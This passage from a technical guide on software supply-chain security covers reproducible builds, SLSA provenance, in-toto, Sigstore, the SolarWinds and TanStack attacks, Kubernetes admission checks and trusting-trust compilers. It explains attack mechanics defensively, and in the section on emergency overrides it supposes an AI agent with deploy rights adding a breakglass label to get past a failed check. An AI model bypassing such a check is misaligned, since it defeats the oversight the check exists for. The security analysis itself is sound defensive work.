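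There are still few rebuilders. Levsen counted five or six for Debian and about five for Arch Linux, and asked his audience to set up more so that they would not have to put all their trust in him.

#### How many have to agree

Users also need a rule for when rebuilders disagree or don't answer. Requiring all three to confirm a package is the safest choice against tampering, but if each one is offline 5% of the time, this rule delays about 14% of updates, some of which will be security fixes. Requiring any two of the three delays only 0.7%, but an attacker then needs only two of them, which raises the risk without a shared flaw from 0.000125 to 0.00725. When a shared flaw is possible, with q = 0.01, the risk rises from about 0.010 to 0.017, a much smaller proportional increase.

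Malka and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the infrastructure for such rules was missing. Users need signed results from each rebuilder, a server with prebuilt packages, and a package manager that compares the two before installing anything. Debian (2026) has since added a package, repro-threshold, that lets its package manager, apt, apply such a threshold.

### What a match does not show

Rebuilders also reproduce anything wrong with the source, as they would have with the xz release archive. In its guidance for packagers, Arch Linux warns that reproducibility cannot guarantee that a program is harmless. A match also doesn't show that anyone approved C1, so someone still has to look up the approval for that revision.

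A match doesn't show that the build tools are trustworthy either, if all the rebuilders used the same ones. Cascadian told an audience in April 2026 that reproducible builds give strong confidence that a program came from a given source, then added "probably". The developers of the Go programming language have gone further than most by making their compiler reproducible, but compiling it still requires an existing compiler.

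A match applies only to the copy that the rebuilders compared. An attacker who controls the registry could give them the genuine image and send a different one to a single customer. The Tor Project, which makes a browser for anonymous use, adopted reproducible builds in 2013 partly because it feared targeted attacks like this. Customers are protected only if they compute the digest of the image they received and compare it with the digest the rebuilders published.

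A mismatch is also inconclusive. In May 2026, 512 source packages for 64-bit PCs in Debian forky did not match. The usual explanation is a date or a path, but Levsen's slides mention in an aside that there might be backdoors among the remaining differences.

### When a build cannot be repeated

Sometimes the team can still make the build repeatable by controlling more of its environment. Malka and colleagues mention a container system by Navarro Leija and others that forces programs inside it to behave the same way on every run, but slows them down. The slowdown may be acceptable for a release, even if it is too great for everyday builds.

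No such system helps if a dependency has disappeared, as happened with most of the F-Droid apps that no longer built. The team then needs a copy it saved earlier, such as a vendored one.

The team can also accept a looser comparison, as Dietrich, White and colleagues did for Python. Google's OSS Rebuild also does this, removing dates and sorting archive entries before it compares packages. The result then depends on which differences the rules ignore. Ignoring the date in an archive's header is fairly safe, though a program could in principle read that date and act on it. Ignoring a whole folder because it "only contains documentation" is much riskier, since a later build step might run a script from it. Malka and colleagues think looser comparisons may be unnecessary, given how many packages in nixpkgs match exactly. Exact matching is a reasonable goal for a distribution that controls its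 own builds, but a team that required it of Python packages today would have to reject most of them.

When only part of an artifact fails to match, the team can compare the rest exactly and examine the part that differs by hand. If one of the invoice image's 4,000 files differs, someone can inspect that file with diffoscope. This is slow, and it gives weaker evidence if the file is a compiled program, because a small change there can be hard to interpret.

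If the team can't reproduce the web library's npm package, it can instead build the library from reviewed source and use that copy. The two copies don't have to match, because the team no longer runs the published one. However, the team then relies entirely on its own build machine and has to repeat this work for every update.

If none of these is practical, the team has to rely on provenance, which means trusting the build system that made the record.

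## Signed records that link source to artifact

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact or revision that identifies its subject by digest. Provenance is one type of attestation, and a build system can produce it because it handles both the source and the finished image.

### A record for the invoice service

SLSA recommends a format for provenance. A simplified record for the invoice image might look like this:

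```
artifact:      invoices, digest D1
builder:       GitHub Actions, hosted machine
build type:    container image, built by a script in the repository
parameters:    repository shop/invoices, branch main, script build.yml
dependencies:  source revision C1
               base image, digest B1
               web library, digest W1
signature:     made with the builder's key, covers everything above
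```

SLSA lists the source revision among the dependencies because it treats the revision as something else the build fetches. Whoever starts the build chooses the parameters.

The record names the build script but doesn't list its commands. SLSA advises this because the commands change from build to build, so nobody can predict what the list should contain. The repository's name stays the same, and the hash of C1 already fixes the script's contents.

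The list of dependencies may be incomplete, because SLSA requires only a "best effort" to record them, even at its highest build level. The script may have downloaded a program that the record omits. A lock file and a build without network access are better evidence of what went into the artifact.

### Checking the record

Provenance protects nobody until someone checks it. Suppose the team writes a program that decides whether to accept an image. The team first gives it a list of trusted builders with their public keys, the review site's public key, and the values it expects for the invoice service. The program then takes these steps and rejects the image at the first failure:

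1. Compute the image's digest from its bytes. The result is D1.
2. Verify the signature on the provenance with a trusted builder's public key.
3. Confirm that the record is about D1. Otherwise an attacker could attach a genuine record that belongs to another image.
4. Confirm that the record has the expected format and that the key belongs to the builder it names.
5. Compare the repository, build type and parameters with the expected values. Reject any unfamiliar parameter, since it might be a compiler flag that changes what the service does.
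6. Read the source revision, C1, from the record.
7. Fetch the review record for C1 and verify its signature with the review site's public key.
8. Confirm that the review record is about C1, in the same repository and on the main branch, and that the required people approved it.
9. Compare the other dependencies with the lock file and base image that C1 specifies, and check their provenance if they have any.

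Teams usually leave out steps 6 to 8, which join the build record to the review record through the revision's hash. SLSA's instructions for verifying artifacts don't include them either. Without these steps, the program verifies only that a trusted builder made the image from the right repository.

Suppose an administrator pushes revision X7 straight to main without review, and the build system builds it. The provenance is accurate and passes the first five steps. The program rejects the image only when it looks for an approval of X7 and finds none.

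The join also fails for honest builds if the two records refer to different revisions. If the reviewer approves C1 and a squash merge turns it into M1, the provenance records M1, which has no approval. The review site then has to sign a statement about M1 itself, as SLSA's source track requires for new revisions on protected branches. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) calls build and source records complementary and says that policy connects them, leaving each team to write that policy.

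The team also has to decide where the expected values come from. It can declare them itself, or accept the first version of a package and raise an alarm when a later version's provenance looks different. The second method is easy to start with, but if the first version was malicious, the program will accept later malicious versions with similar provenance. SLSA suggests that two people approve any change to the expected values, because an attacker who can edit them doesn't need to forge anything.

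Repeating all nine steps for every dependency is a lot of work. One trusted verifier can do them and publish a signed summary, which SLSA calls a Verification Summary Attestation. Everyone else then checks a single signature, but has to trust the verifier's judgment as well as the original records.

### SLSA's build levels

Two records with identical fields can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how easily someone could have falsified them. SLSA distinguishes three build levels:

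| Level | What it requires | What it guards against | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, signed or not | Honest mistakes, such as building the wrong revision | Everyone who could have written or changed the record |
| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build and signs the provenance | Changes to the artifact after the build | The platform, and everyone who can influence the build |
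| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build by other users of the platform or by someone with stolen credentials | The platform and its administrators |

At Level 3, every build gets a fresh environment, and no build may plant false entries in a cache that another build uses. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. Fewer people can then tamper with a build, but users have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

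Level 3 does not protect against a malicious platform administrator. It also applies to only one build, so a Level 3 image can contain a library with no provenance. The single-build scope is deliberate, because otherwise a project could not reach a level until all its suppliers had. The invoice team therefore can't treat "Level 3" as a rating of everything in the image.

### in-toto

SLSA's provenance describes a single build. in-toto, a framework hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, can tie together a whole series of steps. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and rules for the files that pass between them. A layout for the invoice service might have three steps:

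- Checkout: a machine with the first key fetches the files of C1.
- Build: the build system, with the second key, starts from exactly these files and produces the image.
- Scan: a security scanner, with the third key, examines the image and leaves it unchanged.

During each step, a program records the files' digests before and after, then signs the record with that step's key. The verifier checks the layout's signature, then checks that an allowed key signed each record and that the digests agree from one step to the next. If someone replaces D1 between the build and the scan, their records contain different digests. If someone skips the scan, its record is missing.

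Matching records prove that the holders of the listed keys reported a consistent series of steps. The user still has to trust that the owner chose sensible steps and keys, and that each key holder reported honestly. A build system can insert a back door, sign the digest of the result, and still satisfy the layout. The owner can reduce this risk by writing a layout that requires several independent parties to perform the build and report the same output.

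in-toto also has a general format for attestations, and SLSA recommends it for provenance. in-toto supplies the envelope for a signed statement, while SLSA specifies what build provenance has to contain.

### Sigstore

A team that keeps one signing key for years has to protect it for years, and a thief can use a copy until somebody notices. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by giving each build a new key:

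1. GitHub issues the build job an identity token, a short-lived credential that names the repository and workflow.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to this workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The job signs the provenance and throws away the private key.
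5. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that only accepts additions. The entry's time lets a verifier confirm, even years later, that the job signed while the certificate was valid.

The verifier's list of trusted builders can then contain the workflow's identity instead of a fixed key. A valid signature proves that someone with a token for this workflow signed these bytes at this time. The proof depends on GitHub issuing tokens only to the right jobs, Fulcio checking those tokens, and Rekor keeping an accurate log.

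The log makes a bad signature hard to hide, but doesn't prevent one. If an attacker signs an image with the identity of the invoice service's release workflow, the entry remains in the log, but someone has to compare the log with the team's own list of releases to find it.

Public logs also help against an attacker who sends a different file to a single customer. According to SLSA, the Go programming language's checksum database guarantees that everyone who downloads a package from the same address gets the same file.

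### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a suite of programs that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that SolarWinds dated the first intrusion to 4 September 2019 and that the attackers soon began testing ways to get code into Orion. Sunspot, the tool they eventually used, was probably finished on 20 February 2020, judging by the date in its file.

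CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that helped with the investigation, explains how it worked. Sunspot ran on a build server and started again whenever the server did. It then took these steps:

1. Once a second, it looked for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft program that runs the compilation.
2. It read that program's memory to find out whether the server was building Orion.
3. If so, it checked that one source file, InventoryManager.cs, was the version it expected. An unexpected version might have made the build fail, and developers would have investigated.
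4. It saved a copy of the file and put a version with a backdoor in its place before the compiler read it.
5. When MsBuild.exe finished, it put the original file back.

Sunspot changed only the server's working copy, so the repository did not contain the malicious code. The attackers also turned off compiler warnings around that code so that nothing unusual would appear in the build log.

SolarWinds then signed the update as usual. The attackers didn't need a stolen key for this method, because the normal release process signed whatever the server had compiled. The Hacker News (2021) also mentions preliminary evidence that the attackers had compromised the code signing infrastructure.

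Up to 18,000 customers received the tampered updates, according to Vumetric's *'Sunspot' Malware Used to Insert Backdoor Into SolarWinds Product* (2021). SecurityWeek reports that the attackers seem to have sent further malware to only a few hundred of them. The attack became public in December 2020. SC Media reports that SolarWinds later found two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, appeared related to it.

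The evidence available to a careful customer or to SolarWinds would have given these results:

| Evidence | Would it have exposed the backdoor? |
|---|---|
| SolarWinds' signature on the update | No. SolarWinds signed after the compilation. |
| A review record for the source revision | No. The approved source was clean. |
| Signed provenance from the build system | No. It would have paired the clean revision with the digest of the backdoored program. |
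| in-toto records of the files before and after the build | Probably not. Sunspot made the swap after the build had started and undid it when the build ended. |
| A second build on the same server | No. Sunspot would have inserted the same backdoor again. |
| A rebuild on a clean machine | Yes, if honest builds of Orion were identical. |

The in-toto records would have failed because of a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The program that records digests reads the source file before the compiler does, and Sunspot changed the file between the two reads. If the compiler had recorded each file's digest as it read the file, it would have recorded the digest of the backdoored version, although malware with Sunspot's access to other programs' memory might have altered that record too.

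A Level 3 platform might have prevented the attack. It creates a new environment for every build, so malware left behind by one build can't affect the next. But if the attackers had controlled the platform itself, they could have put Sunspot into every new environment. SLSA claims only that its higher levels make such an attack harder.

Customers could not have done the rebuild, because Orion's source is not public. According to SLSA, a company with secret source code has to either show it to several outside rebuilders, which is unacceptable in many cases, or set up independent build systems of its own, which is probably too expensive. But for a product with 18,000 customers in danger, one extra build system that shares no administrators or passwords with the first seems a reasonable expense.

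### Malicious packages with valid provenance

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm within about six minutes. The malicious versions carried valid provenance, and according to Unit 42, they were apparently the first malicious npm packages to do so.

TanStack's own account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, gives the sequence:

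1. The attacker copied the repository and proposed a change from the copy. One of TanStack's workflows, which measured the size of the compiled code, automatically ran the attacker's code with access to the project's build cache.
2. At 11:29 UTC, the job saved altered package files in the cache, under the name that the release workflow would later look up. Two minutes later, the attacker turned the proposal into an empty one and closed it.
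3. At 19:15, a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless fix. This started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files from the cache.
4. The malware ran inside the release job and took the job's identity token from the machine's memory. npm accepts such tokens in place of a password, so the malware published the packages directly.

The tests had failed, so the workflow's own publishing step never ran. TanStack's advisory, as copied in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), says that the attacker did not modify the publishing workflow and that the malware reused the memory-reading method from the changed-files attack of March 2025.

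Anyone who installed an affected version ran a program that stole passwords and keys. The program also published infected versions of other packages the victim maintained, which spread the attack to more than 170 packages. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes how the attack reached the company, which makes monitoring software, on the same day.

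#### Why the record was true and did not help

The provenance named GitHub's hosted build machine, the TanStack/router repository, the release workflow and the main branch. SLSA confirms that these details were accurate. The signatures were also valid, because the malware had used the stolen token to get a certificate from Fulcio. Short-lived certificates did not prevent this, because the malware was running inside the job while the token was valid.

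A check for an approved revision would probably have passed too, because the two release runs started from ordinary changes that maintainers had merged into main, and neither change contained the attacker's code. The records were correct about where the job ran and which revision started it, but they did not establish that the packages contained only what that revision produces.

SLSA also allows the build steps to supply the digest of their own output. Computing the digest elsewhere wouldn't stop someone who controls those steps from putting malicious bytes into the output, and a correct digest would match those bytes.

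Several news reports said that the packages had Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project disagrees and rates npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, because the platform let one job alter another's cache and let the build steps reach the signing identity. The project says a Level 3 platform would have blocked the altered cache. It has an interest in defending its own levels, but version 1.2 of its specification had banned both practices months before the attack.

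Level 3 would not stop every attack of this kind. If the attacker had put the malware into a library that TanStack's build legitimately downloads, an isolated build would have included the malware and produced accurate provenance. An acknowledged limitation of SLSA is that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still produce provenance that passes every check.

SLSA estimates that an alarm for packages published from a failed run would have caught the attack within minutes, since both release runs had ended in failure. TanStack had no such alarm and learned of the attack from outsiders about half an hour after it began. TanStack wrote that it was lucky the malware broke the tests, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours.

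Anyone who had independently rebuilt the packages from the same revision, without TanStack's cache, would have gotten clean ones. The published packages contained an extra file of about 2.3 megabytes, which would have looked suspicious to anyone comparing the two. But the comparison would have protected only users who waited for it before installing.

The attack also shows why the review check has to cover the branch. To start the malware, the packages referred to a commit under the address of TanStack's repository. The commit existed only in an attacker's fork, but GitHub serves commits from all forks under the original repository's address. A verifier that checks only the repository's name and the commit hash could mistake someone else's code for the project's.

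### Provenance compared with rebuilding

| | Provenance | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Secure and assess one build platform, then check each artifact automatically | Make each program's build repeatable, keep its old dependencies and build every release again |
| Trust | The build platform and, at Level 2, everyone who can influence the build | At least one rebuilder that the attacker has not compromised |
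| Coverage | Almost any program, including those with secret source or unrepeatable builds | Repeatable programs whose source the rebuilder may see |
| SolarWinds and TanStack | Would have missed the first and did miss the second | Would probably have exposed both |

Provenance saves a lot of work for an organization with many programs, because a security engineer assesses the build platform once and a computer can then check thousands of artifacts. SLSA gives this as a reason to trust a few platforms instead of every developer who can upload a package. This saving, along with the fact that many builds don't produce the same output twice, also explains why SLSA allows rebuilding as one way to meet its requirements but doesn't mandate it.

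However, provenance depends on the security of the build platform. An attacker who compromises the platform, or one of its jobs, can obtain a genuine record for a malicious artifact. With rebuilding, the same attacker also has to compromise the rebuilders. Provenance is still effective against attackers outside the build. Someone who publishes a file with a maintainer's stolen npm password, or uploads an altered file directly as in the Codecov attack, can't get the project's build system to sign a record for that file.

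The invoice team can have GitHub Actions produce provenance for every build, which takes little effort, and have another organization rebuild the releases that customers receive. The rebuilder should sign its own record containing C1 and the digest it obtained. If both records contain C1 and D1, a verifier can link either one to the same approval, and an attacker would have to falsify both builds to get a different image accepted.

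## Checks at deployment and after

Suppose the build system and an independent rebuilder have both signed records connecting C1 to D1, but the production server checks neither. An attacker who can upload images to the registry doesn't need to forge a record, because the server will also start an image that has none. Kubernetes works this way unless someone adds a check. *Kube-Policies BinauthZ*, a January 2026 article from the financial technology company Block, points out that Kubernetes will run whatever image a request names, even if the company's own build system didn't make it or someone has since swapped it.

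Every deployment also has to pass through the check. If the team puts the check at the end of the build script, an engineer with access to production can skip it by starting an image by hand. The safest place for it is the system that starts programs.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google's check for jobs on Borg has to be automatic, because Borg launches more than four billion containers a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*. Google Cloud warns that the details may change, but in May 2024 a change reached production as follows:

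1. Code review. At least one engineer other than the author approves the change, and the owners of the affected system have to agree. Most of Google's source is in one repository, which gives it a single place to enforce this.
2. Verifiable build. An isolated build system, separate from the employees who start the builds, compiles the code and signs provenance for the result.
3. Container. The build system packages the program as an image. A configuration file names the image and the flags and arguments for starting it.
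4. Service identity. The job runs under an identity, such as "invoice service", that gives it access to databases and other services. Only the people who run the service can deploy jobs under that identity.
5. Check before credentials. Borg's central controller receives the job and checks it against the service's policy. If the job passes, the controller issues a certificate that lets it prove its identity, and Borg starts it. If the job fails, it gets no certificate and does not start.

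The last step applies even to people who have permission to deploy. If an engineer on the invoice team builds an image on a laptop and submits it under the right identity, Borg rejects it because it has no provenance. The certificate also helps protect the data. A program started outside Borg wouldn't have a certificate, so the invoice database could refuse its requests.

Google checks at deployment because the same code may run under several identities with different rules. A test copy of the invoice service with made-up customers needs fewer controls than the real one. Each service has its own policy, and changing it requires a code review.

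The default policy treats configuration like code, so nobody can start D1 with debugging on unless a submitted file contains that setting. Google also keeps the source of deployed code for at least 18 months, even if nobody submitted it to the main repository, so investigators can read what ran. Services without sensitive data may have looser policies or turn the check off, and in rare cases other services get an exception.

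The check relies on the repository to enforce code review and does not verify that a reviewer approved the exact revision. An administrator who managed to submit unreviewed code to the repository could get it past the check.

A job may run for months while its policy changes, so Google checks jobs against their current policies at least once a day. This check also finds jobs that started under an emergency override. If a job no longer complies, Google notifies its owners, but the job may keep running until they act.

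Google also says that human review before deployment doesn't suit iterative development of machine learning code or high-frequency data analysis. A researcher who adjusts and reruns a training program twenty times a day can't easily wait for twenty approvals. Google uses other controls in these cases but doesn't say what they are, so it is hard to judge how well they replace a reviewer.

Introducing such a check takes time. Google at first only logged violations, but Lees and Chuvakin say its operations staff then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually monitors only briefly before blocking violations. Lees and Chuvakin still advise other companies to begin with monitoring, since an existing system may contain many images that would fail.

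### The same check in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers in Pods, groups of one or more containers that run together on one machine. To create a Pod, a person or program sends a request to the cluster's central server. An admission controller is a plugin that intercepts these requests and can change or refuse them. The invoice team could run its program for checking provenance and approvals there.

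Google offers a version of its internal check for GKE, its hosted Kubernetes service, and Block built its own. For each Pod, Block's controller verifies the signature on every image and reads the signed build details, which include the repository, commit, branch and build system. Block can therefore refuse an image built from an experimental branch even if its signature is valid. One of Block's tests checks that the controller rejects an image that is signed with the right key but whose build details list the wrong build system.

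Some clusters check only some of the images they deploy. By default, Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* covers only the namespaces (named sections of a cluster) that carry an opt-in label. If an attacker can create a new namespace, images there go unchecked until an administrator adds the label or changes the default.

The team also has to choose what happens when the check can't be completed. Block allows ten seconds for all the images in a request and normally refuses the Pod if the controller doesn't answer in time. On GKE, Google's check lets the image through if the checking service is unavailable or too slow, and GKE records this as a "fail open" event, according to Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE*. Refusing is safer against an attacker who can overload the checking service, but it means an outage in that service stops all deployments, including security fixes. Block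 makes an exception for the namespaces that contain the cluster's system programs, where a refusal could do the most damage.

GKE can also recheck Pods after they start. Google shut down the older version of this feature on 1 May 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Legacy continuous validation deprecation and shutdown*. A team that missed the announcement would have stopped getting log entries about violations and could have assumed there were none. The replacement can check when someone uploaded an image to the registry, which helps identify services still running last year's release.

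### When the tag moves after the check

An admission controller can check the right image and still let the wrong one run. Suppose the request for a Pod names the image by its tag, "invoices:1.4":

| Time | Event | Image behind the tag |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The controller looks up the tag, finds valid provenance and an approval, and admits the Pod | D1 |
| 12:00:02 | Someone with the registry's password moves the tag | D2 |
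| 12:00:05 | The production server looks up the tag and starts the image | D2 |

Every check passed, but the server is running an image that nobody approved. To prevent this, the controller should look up the tag once, check D1, and write "invoices:1.4@D1" into the Pod's specification before passing the specification on. When a specification contains both a tag and a digest, Kubernetes downloads the image by digest only, according to Kubernetes' *Images*, so moving the tag has no effect. If the attacker deletes D1 from the registry, a server without a stored copy can't start the Pod, and the team will notice.

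The gap can last much longer than five seconds. Under one common setting, the server looks up the tag every time it launches a container. If the invoice service crashes a week later, the server restarts the container inside the existing Pod without another admission check, and the restarted container may run D2. A digest in the specification prevents this too.

Sigstore's controller resolves tags itself so that the image that runs is the one it admitted. Kyverno's controller, described in *verify images*, adds the digest by default and then requires one. It does this after other rules have made their changes, because a later change to the registry's address would undo the check. GKE's check rejects an image named only by a tag, as the forum user rorynickolls found. The verification functions in SUSE's *Signature verifier policies* return the digest they checked, but whoever writes the policy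 has to make sure the container uses it.

Looking up the tag during admission leaves another risk. An attacker could move the tag to D0, last year's release, which has a known security hole. D0 also has valid provenance and an approval, so the controller would admit it. The team can avoid this by putting D1 into the reviewed deployment configuration as soon as the build finishes. Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* describes several tools for this and advises against leaving the lookup until deployment, because the tag may have moved since the team decided to deploy.

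Controllers also store results to save time. Kyverno keeps a successful check for 60 minutes by default, and Block keeps its results for an hour. A stored result for a digest still applies to the same bytes, but if the team discovers a back door in D1 and withdraws its signature, the controller may keep admitting D1 until the result expires.

A deployment gate that compares dates is weaker than one that compares digests. GitHub Security Lab showed this in 2025 with a gate that relied on a date the commit's author supplied.

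### Emergency overrides

If the invoice service fails at three in the morning, the only engineer awake may have to deploy a fix that nobody has reviewed. On Borg, the engineer can bypass the check with an emergency flag but must give a reason. Google logs the reason with a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code, and notifies its central security team and the team that owns the service's identity. Engineers can also use the flag when the check breaks and blocks a good deployment.

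On GKE, an engineer overrides the check by adding a label to the Pod's specification, according to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*. GKE logs every use of the label, even if the image would have passed the check. Cloud Run, another Google service for running containers, also takes a written justification and logs it.

An override lets one person run unreviewed code, so the team has to review it afterwards. For the invoice service, every override could alert a second engineer, who reads the snapshot the next morning and replaces the emergency image with a normal build. A snapshot is more useful for this than a digest because the engineer can read it. The team should also limit who can add the override label on GKE. Otherwise, an AI agent with permission to deploy might add it to get past a failed check.

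### What an artifact check misses

Even if the server runs exactly D1, the service's behavior may depend on things it loads later. In the invoice service, these could include:

| Loaded or changed later | Example | How to connect it to an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime settings | A stored setting turns on debugging output | Keep settings in the repository and deploy a fixed copy |
| Feature flags | A remote switch turns on the page that emails invoices | Require a review to change the switch, and log each change |
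| Plugins | The service loads every file in a certain folder | List the permitted files by digest |
| Scripts from the network | The start command downloads a helper script and runs it | Put the script in the image, or check its digest first |
| Code generated while running | The service turns a customer's report template into code | Review the generator and limit what its code can access |
| Model weights and prompts | A help assistant loads the "latest" model and a prompt from a database | Record the digest of each approved version and load only those |

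Kubernetes settings can change after approval, just as tags can. A Pod can read its settings from a ConfigMap, a list of values that Kubernetes stores separately. The Pod's specification refers to the ConfigMap by name, so someone can change the values without changing the specification or the image. To prevent this, the team can mark each ConfigMap as immutable and create a new one, with a new name, for every change. The reviewed specification then refers to one fixed set of values.

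The reviewer has usually approved the code for both settings of a feature flag, but not for every combination of flags. Twenty independent on/off flags have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Turning on the email page after another flag has moved the ownership check could expose customers' invoices, even though each piece of code passed review. Investigators can at least use a log of flag changes to find which combination was active at the time.

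The approved program can check plugins and downloaded scripts itself. If C1 contains the digest of the one permitted plugin, and the service refuses to load any other, the approval of C1 covers that plugin too. If a program downloads whatever a web address currently offers, the reviewer has no fixed code to approve. Malicious code may also write more code to disk or download it while running, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Applications and Supply Chain* notes. Making the container's files read-only blocks some of this, but not code that stays in memory.

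Code that a program generates while running has no digest that anyone could approve in advance. This matters little for the compiler inside a JavaScript engine, which follows fixed rules to turn approved code into machine instructions, but it matters more if the help assistant writes a new script for each customer's question. The team can instead approve limits on those scripts, such as no network access and read access only to the current customer's invoices.

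A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often billions of them, so nobody can review them by reading them. A digest can still connect a weights file to the tests it passed, so that the service doesn't load an untested replacement. If a vendor hosts the model, the team can't compute this digest and has to trust the vendor's version name. A prompt is ordinary text, and changing it deserves review like any other change. If someone deletes the sentence "Discuss only the current customer's invoices", the assistant may behave very differently even though D1 stays the same.

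### Remote attestation

Only the invoice company can see its admission checks. A customer who wants to know what the server runs has to take the company's word for it. Remote attestation provides evidence from the server's hardware instead. Designs differ, but a typical one works like this:

1. When the server starts, built-in code computes the digest of the first program before running it. That program does the same for the next one, and so on up to the invoice service.
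2. A security chip adds each digest to a running value that software can extend but not overwrite. If the value is r and the next program has digest d, the new value is H(r ‖ d), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two. A program that loads later can't remove the digest of an earlier one.
3. The customer's device sends a random number. The chip signs this number and the running value with a private key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the company from reusing an old answer.
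4. The device checks the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares the value with the one that the approved software should produce.
5. If they match, the device encrypts its data with a public key that the chip has tied to this software. Otherwise the company could answer from a clean server and send the data to another one.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, uses remote attestation for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request only for servers whose signed measurements match a release in a public log. Apple also publishes the software images so outside researchers can examine them.

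The measurements describe only what a server loaded. If an attacker exploits a bug in an approved program, the program's behavior may change while its measurement stays the same. The measurements also leave out settings and prompts that load later, unless the design includes them.

A matching value also doesn't show that the software was built from reviewed source code. Apple has published source code for only some components, so researchers can't rebuild the rest and have to study the compiled programs.

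The customer also has to trust the chip and its maker. The 2025 paper "TEE.fail" demonstrates an attack that uses a device placed between an Intel server processor and its memory to extract the key that signs measurements. Someone with that key can sign false ones. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company running it has and outsiders rarely do.

### Public logs of released binaries

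The public log in Apple's system is an example of binary transparency, in which the publisher records the digest of every release in a public, append-only log like Sigstore's Rekor. If devices reject software that isn't in the log, an attacker can't give one customer a special version without leaving public evidence.

A device can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value, the root, is left. To prove that D1 is among 1,048,576 entries, the log supplies 20 hashes, which the device combines with D1 to recompute the root. A similar proof confirms that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

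A dishonest log operator could show one root to a targeted customer and another to everyone else. Independent parties called witnesses can prevent this by checking that entries have only been added to the log and signing its root. The devices accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

Google keeps a log of this kind for its Pixel phones, listing the digests of the system images it has released. An owner can connect the phone to a computer, read the digest of the installed image and look it up in the log. A match confirms that Google published the image to everyone, but not that the image is harmless or that anyone reviewed its source.

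Few owners are likely to do this by hand, and a phone with altered software could report the digest of a genuine image. An iPhone checks Apple's servers automatically before sending a request, and the server's hardware signs the digests, which makes them much harder to fake with altered software.

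## Build tools that compromise what they build

The invoice company's server may run exactly D1, with a valid approval, accurate provenance and a matching rebuild, and the program may still contain code that is in no source file. The compiler can add that code during the build. In a trusting-trust attack, the compiler's own source is clean too, so a reviewer can't find the attack by reading it. The compromised build tool inserts the attacker's code into what it builds, including later copies of itself.

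### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler is a program, so another compiler has to compile it. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an earlier version to compile it. The first version has to come from elsewhere, such as a version written in another language. After that, each version compiles the next. Jansen (2025), whose thesis describes building the Linux distribution NixOS from source, says this is the usual arrangement for the compilers behind Linux systems.

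A compiler binary therefore has two origins, the source code and the older binary that compiled it, and reviewers read only the source. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gives a harmless example of something that comes from the binary alone. C programmers write "\n" for a line break, which the computer stores as the number 10. Thompson's C compiler was itself a C program, and the part that handled "\n" looked roughly like this:

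```
if (c == 'n') return('\n');
```

This line defines "\n" as "\n". It works because the binary that compiles it already contains the number 10. Now suppose the developers want to add "\v", the vertical tab, which has the number 11:

1. They write `return(11)`, because the existing compiler would reject "\v".
2. They compile the compiler and install the result, which accepts "\v".
3. They change the line to `return('\v')` and compile again.

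The number 11 is now in the compiler's binary but no longer in its source. Thompson wrote that this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. If the developers use version control, the 11 is still in the repository's history. An attacker can get code into the binary the same way, but has no reason to commit the first step to a shared repository.

### From an Air Force report to Thompson's lecture

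The idea of a compiler that preserves its own back door is older than Thompson's lecture. Karger and Schell analyzed the security of Multics, a multi-user operating system, for the US Air Force between March 1972 and June 1973, and reported the results in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974).

Karger and Schell planted trap doors, hidden ways around the system's protection, to see whether anyone would notice. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recall putting one into the development system at MIT and later confirming that the manufacturer, Honeywell, had delivered it to a computer in the Pentagon. They had made it harmless, but changing one instruction would have activated it. Although their original report hinted at this trap door, nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

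These trap doors were changes to compiled files, so the report suggested that customers recompile the system from source. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source for this purpose. But Karger and Schell also saw that an attacker could put a trap door in the compiler for PL/I, the main language of Multics, which would add trap doors to the operating system while the customer recompiled it. The compiler's trap door could also preserve itself by detecting when the compiler was compiling its own source.

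Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, carried out the attack that Karger and Schell had only described. He used it on an early version of Unix and explained it in his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, a major prize in computing. He credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" because he had forgotten who wrote it. Karger and Schell then gave him a copy of their report, and he corrected the reference in a reprint.

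The report also influenced the US government's criteria for trusted computer systems, whose highest class, A1, required developers to generate new versions from source with a compiler under strict configuration control. This makes it harder to tamper with the compiler, but it doesn't help if the compiler was already compromised when the controls began.

### Thompson's two rules

Thompson's target was login, the program that checks a user's password. He gave the compiler two rules:

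- When compiling login, add code that accepts one extra password for any user.
- When compiling the compiler, add the code for both rules.

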